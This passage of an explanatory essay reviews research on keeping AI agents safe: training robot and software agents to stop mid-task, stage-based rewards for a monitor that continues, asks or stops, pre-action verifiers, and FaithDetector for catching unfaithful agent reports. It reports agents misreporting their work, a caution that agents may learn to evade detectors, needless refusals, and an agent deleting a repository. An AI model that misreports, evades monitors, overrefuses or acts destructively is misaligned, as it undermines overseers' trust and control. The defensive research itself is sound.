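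The results also suggest that learning to handle particular hazards transfers poorly. The 460 demonstrations covered five kinds of hazard and raised the avoidance rate on a separate set of attacks by only about six points. Refusals seem to have transferred much better. But an attack counted as avoided whenever the harm did not happen, even if the agent had refused needlessly or failed at the job, so part of the gain may be general caution. Distinguishing that caution from real transfer would require running the same tasks with the danger removed and counting how often the agent still refused.

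The point at which a demonstration stops also matters. In *Teaching Vision-Language-Action Models to Stop Safely* (November 2026), Liu, Wang and colleagues taught a model controlling simulated robot arms to hold still instead of carrying out a prohibited task, such as putting a bowl on a plate. They then let the original model begin the task and handed control to the retrained one partway through.

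When every training example of holding still came from before the gripper first closed on an object, the retrained model behaved well if it controlled the arm from the start, but completed the prohibited task in 98.7% to 100% of runs if it took over later. Spreading the same number of examples over the whole task reduced completions after a takeover to 0.6%, so the training needed to include examples of stopping partway through the task.

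An agent that has learned only to refuse a suspicious request at the start could have the same weakness. It might decline to delete a database with no backup but carry on if it discovers the problem after deleting the first of ten tables. Its training demonstrations should therefore include stops at several points in a job.

Demonstrations should also show how to stop safely. One rival method taught the robot to return to its starting position. After a midway takeover, the robot never finished the prohibited placement of a bottle, but something dropped or fell in 65% of those runs. If a database agent stopped halfway through moving data, it could leave the system unusable, so the operator in the demonstration might have to restore the previous version before stopping.

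Liu and colleagues also tried training the robot only to hold still, without demonstrations of permitted tasks. The robot then almost never completed prohibited tasks, but it also never completed a permitted one. Their experiments used one type of model and only tasks for which holding still was a safe response. A robot carrying something unstable would need a different response.

### Rewarding the resulting state

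Reinforcement learning can reward the state an agent leaves behind instead of what it says. In the paired environments, the agent would earn 1 for deleting the database when there is a good backup or leaving it alone when there is none, and 0 otherwise. If half the jobs lack a backup, its average reward is

(1 + discrimination) / 2

Agent A would earn 0.90. An agent that always deletes would earn only 0.50, as would one that always stops, so neither habit can substitute for reading the result. This depends on the balance between the two kinds of job. If only 1% of the training jobs lack a backup, an agent that always deletes earns 0.99 and gains almost nothing by checking.

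The final state can hide harm along the way. For instance, an agent might enter a password on a fake login page, close the page and complete the task elsewhere, so that everything looks normal at the end. Kang, Yin and colleagues therefore made a second copy of each task with a hazard in it, checked for that hazard after every step, and labeled the whole run unsafe if the agent ever triggered it. They define the reward for a run as

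r = r_c × r_s

where r_c, from 0 to 1, measures how much of the task the agent completed, and r_s is 1 if it never triggered the hazard and 0 if it did. An agent that avoids the hazard by doing nothing earns no more than one that completes the task unsafely.

They used both conditions to select demonstrations and kept 460 runs from 914 tasks with a hazard. But their later reinforcement learning used only ordinary tasks and rewarded only completion, so the study does not show how well the combined reward trains an agent. That stage raised ordinary task completion from 49.7% to 54.2% and lowered attack avoidance from 66.3% to 64.3%.

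The program that scores the state also has to distinguish correct results from incorrect ones. Kang, Yin and colleagues tested each scoring program on the untouched starting state, a correct result, and several plausible mistakes. In one task, the agent had to enter a formula in a spreadsheet and display the answer to two decimal places. The program gave 0 to the starting state, 1 to the correct result, and 0.5 to results that met only one of the two requirements. The researchers discarded a task if its scoring program still failed such tests after two repairs.

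### When to continue, ask or stop

Stopping is sometimes too strong a response. If the backup is missing but the user is available, the agent can ask whether anyone still needs the data. Gu and colleagues trained their monitor to choose among continuing, asking and stopping, with rewards that depend on how close the harm is. Their labels mark the first sign of danger, the action that breaks a rule, and the last step at which someone could still prevent the harm.

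| Stage | Continue | Ask | Stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any sign of danger | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| After the first sign, before the harmful action | −1 | +1 | +0.5 |
| At the harmful action, if the harm is still preventable later | −1 | 0 | +1 |
| After the harmful action, while the harm is still preventable | −1 | −0.5 | +1 |
| Last chance to prevent the harm | −1 | −1 | +1 |

Suppose the company keeps deleted databases in a recycle bin for an hour. The empty backup folder is the first sign of danger, and asking earns the most reward until the agent issues the deletion command. After that, stopping earns the most. Without a recycle bin, the deletion command is also the last chance, and only stopping earns a reward.

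Gu and colleagues gave safe steps the same total weight as steps that called for intervention, because safe steps would otherwise dominate the training. They also had the monitor write rules explaining why its recurring false alarms were harmless. They kept a rule only if it cleared at least half of a sample of those false alarms and none of the real violations they tried it on.

| Training of the small monitor | Harmful runs not stopped in time | Safe runs flagged |
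|---|---|---|
| None | 33.3% | 35.9% |
| Imitation of labeled examples | 35.4% | 18.2% |
| Then rewards by stage | 27.2% | 20.9% |
| Then feedback on its reasoning | 27.6% | 20.0% |

Imitation mostly taught the monitor to leave safe work alone, and the rewards taught it to catch more harm. The feedback on reasoning pointed the monitor to the evidence for each intervention and to its rules about false alarms. This feedback barely changed these totals, but it raised the share of matched pairs in which the monitor flagged only the harmful run from 68.2% to 75.5%. The gain supports recording why a result mattered, although the feedback combined several kinds of information.

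The finished monitor would still interrupt one safe run in five and miss more than a quarter of the harmful ones. A version twice the size missed 21.7% of harmful runs but flagged 25.2% of safe ones. The monitors evaluated recorded runs, so nobody answered the questions they generated, and the study cannot establish that posing those questions would have led to a better outcome.

### Checks that do not rely on the agent's word

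A developer can also have ordinary software inspect an action before it takes effect. *Look Before You Leap* (Althoubi, 2026) tested this on 9,930 commands for 482 programs. The software checks that the command has valid syntax, that the program exists, and that the program accepts the options, typically in less than three milliseconds.

The verifier caught 95.8% of the invalid commands and rejected 10.0% of the valid ones. All the false alarms came from checking options against incomplete help pages. Checking only syntax and program names produced no false alarms and caught half of the invalid commands, though that share depends on how many errors of each type Althoubi put in the test. A company could block commands that fail the syntax or program-name check and only issue a warning for doubtful options.

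The same study found that the form of an action can determine whether software catches a mistake. Edits that gave only line numbers silently corrupted the file 99.1% of the time when the file had shifted by one line. Edits that quoted the exact text to replace failed visibly if the text did not match.

None of this would save the database, because a command that deletes the only copy of the data can be valid. To prevent the loss, the program would have to restore the backup to a spare machine, compare it with the original, and refuse the deletion if the two do not match. This check takes longer and works only for dangers that someone has anticipated.

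For less predictable dangers, a model has to decide what to look for. *Action Verification Through Conjecture and Refutation for Language Model Agents* (Oh, Heo and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that has to split a dinner bill among the people who attended. The agent confirms the amount and the guest list, but misses a message in which one guest canceled. The paper's method, BlackSwan, looks for ways the action could be wrong instead of checking whether it is right.

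Before an agent changes anything, BlackSwan has it state what the action should achieve and list specific ways it could fail. For the deletion, the list might include a backup that belongs to a different database or sits on the same disk. The agent then investigates with read-only commands. It must use the observed output to confirm or dismiss every suspected failure, deferring only those it can't check without carrying out the action. One confirmed failure blocks the action.

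This raised the success rate from 58.4% to 84.7% on the harder tasks in a simulated set of phone and web applications. In a separate comparison, looking for errors improved performance by 5.6 percentage points when the agent had to write down its suspicions before investigating, but by only 0.1 points when it did not. Writing suspicions down first makes it harder for the agent to consider only the problems it expects to rule out.

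BlackSwan rejected the last action in 20.7% of tasks that eventually failed and 2.9% of those that succeeded. A rival method that looks for supporting evidence rejected it in 1.8% of failed tasks and 4.1% of successful ones, which suggests that its final check did not distinguish failures from successes. But if a rejection led the agent to fix its work, the task would count as a success, so these figures probably understate how useful both methods were.

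The extra scrutiny is expensive. On three of the four models that Oh and colleagues tested, BlackSwan completed 1.39 to 2.25 times as many tasks as an agent with no verification, at 1.5 to 9.4 times the cost. It rejected 54.4% of all the actions it examined, and the study does not report how many of the rejected actions were correct. The agent also judges the evidence itself and can still misread it.

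After the work is done, a detector can compare the agent's report with the log. Yang and colleagues built one called FaithDetector, which uses GPT-6 Astra to identify each claim in a report, search the log up to that point for evidence, and judge whether the claim is faithful. Their baseline was the same model given a simple request to find unfaithful claims. FaithDetector scored 93.06% and the baseline 80.42% on macro-F1, which combines precision and recall into one score for each type of claim and averages those scores.

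| | Unfaithful claims caught | Faithful claims flagged | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| FaithDetector | 87.0% | 2.2% | 0.85 |
| Baseline | 59.7% | 4.2% | 0.56 |

Of the test's 2,356 claims, FaithDetector missed about 63 unfaithful ones and raised about 42 false alarms. In one false alarm, an agent wrote that installing some software had created a certain file. The installation normally does this, but FaithDetector flagged the claim because nobody had confirmed that the file was there. It correctly flagged a claim that a page had "infinite scroll", when users had to press a button to load more.

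FaithDetector cannot undo a deletion, and it can check only what the log records. Yang and colleagues also warn that training an agent against an imperfect detector may teach it to evade the detector. Penalizing only false claims could make agents hedge everything. Yang and colleagues suggest giving the grader three reports on identical work, one overstated, one accurate and one too cautious. All three should get the same score for the work, but only the accurate one should get full marks for reporting.

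### Removing checks that change nothing

A company that adopted all these measures would recreate the clutter found on building sites. *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 17 ways of getting coding agents to verify their work, using seven models and two sets of programming tasks. An automated message telling the agent to run and check its work before finishing raised the average success rate by 2.6 percentage points on one set and lowered it by 0.5 on the other. Rejecting the agent's first attempt to finish raised success by 2.1 to 6.2 points, but the runs cost about 1.5 to 1.8 times as much as those with no added verification. Review by a separate model raised success by 3.9 to 9.5 points and increased the average cost by at most a quarter.

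A check can also do damage. In one run, an agent instructed to verify its work deleted a code repository to prepare for another test. This removed a component the finished system needed, and the agent failed a task it had passed without the instructions.

To decide which of its own checks to drop, a company can plant the fault that each check is supposed to catch and see what changes. It can't decide this from the averages above. It also can't rely on a count of how often each check has stopped an agent, because a useful check may never have had a fault to catch.

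| Result with a planted fault | Likely meaning | Response |
|---|---|---|
| The check's output stays the same | It cannot detect this fault | Redesign it, or remove it if it catches nothing else |
| The output changes but the agent continues | The agent ignores the result | Retrain the agent, or have software block the action |
| The agent stops, and would also stop without this check | Another check catches the same fault | Remove one of the two and test again |
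| The agent stops only when this check is present | The check protects something | Keep it |

If the agent ignores a check's bad results, the check never changes a decision, but removing it would mean losing a check that still detects faults. The company could also wrongly remove two checks that catch the same fault, because separate tests would show that removing either one lets no more faults through. It should remove one, then test the other again.

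A company can most safely try removing a check on a copy of the system first, then on real jobs that someone can easily reverse. During the trial, software can keep running the check without showing the agent the result. If the hidden check finds a fault that the agent misses, the company knows what the check was contributing and can restore it.

If removing a check makes no difference in a trial with 100 planted faults, the check could still matter for up to about 3% of similar faults, and for any number of faults of other kinds. A company might still remove a check that takes an hour and protects data it can recreate, but it would be foolish to remove one that takes a few milliseconds and guards the only copy of a customer's records.
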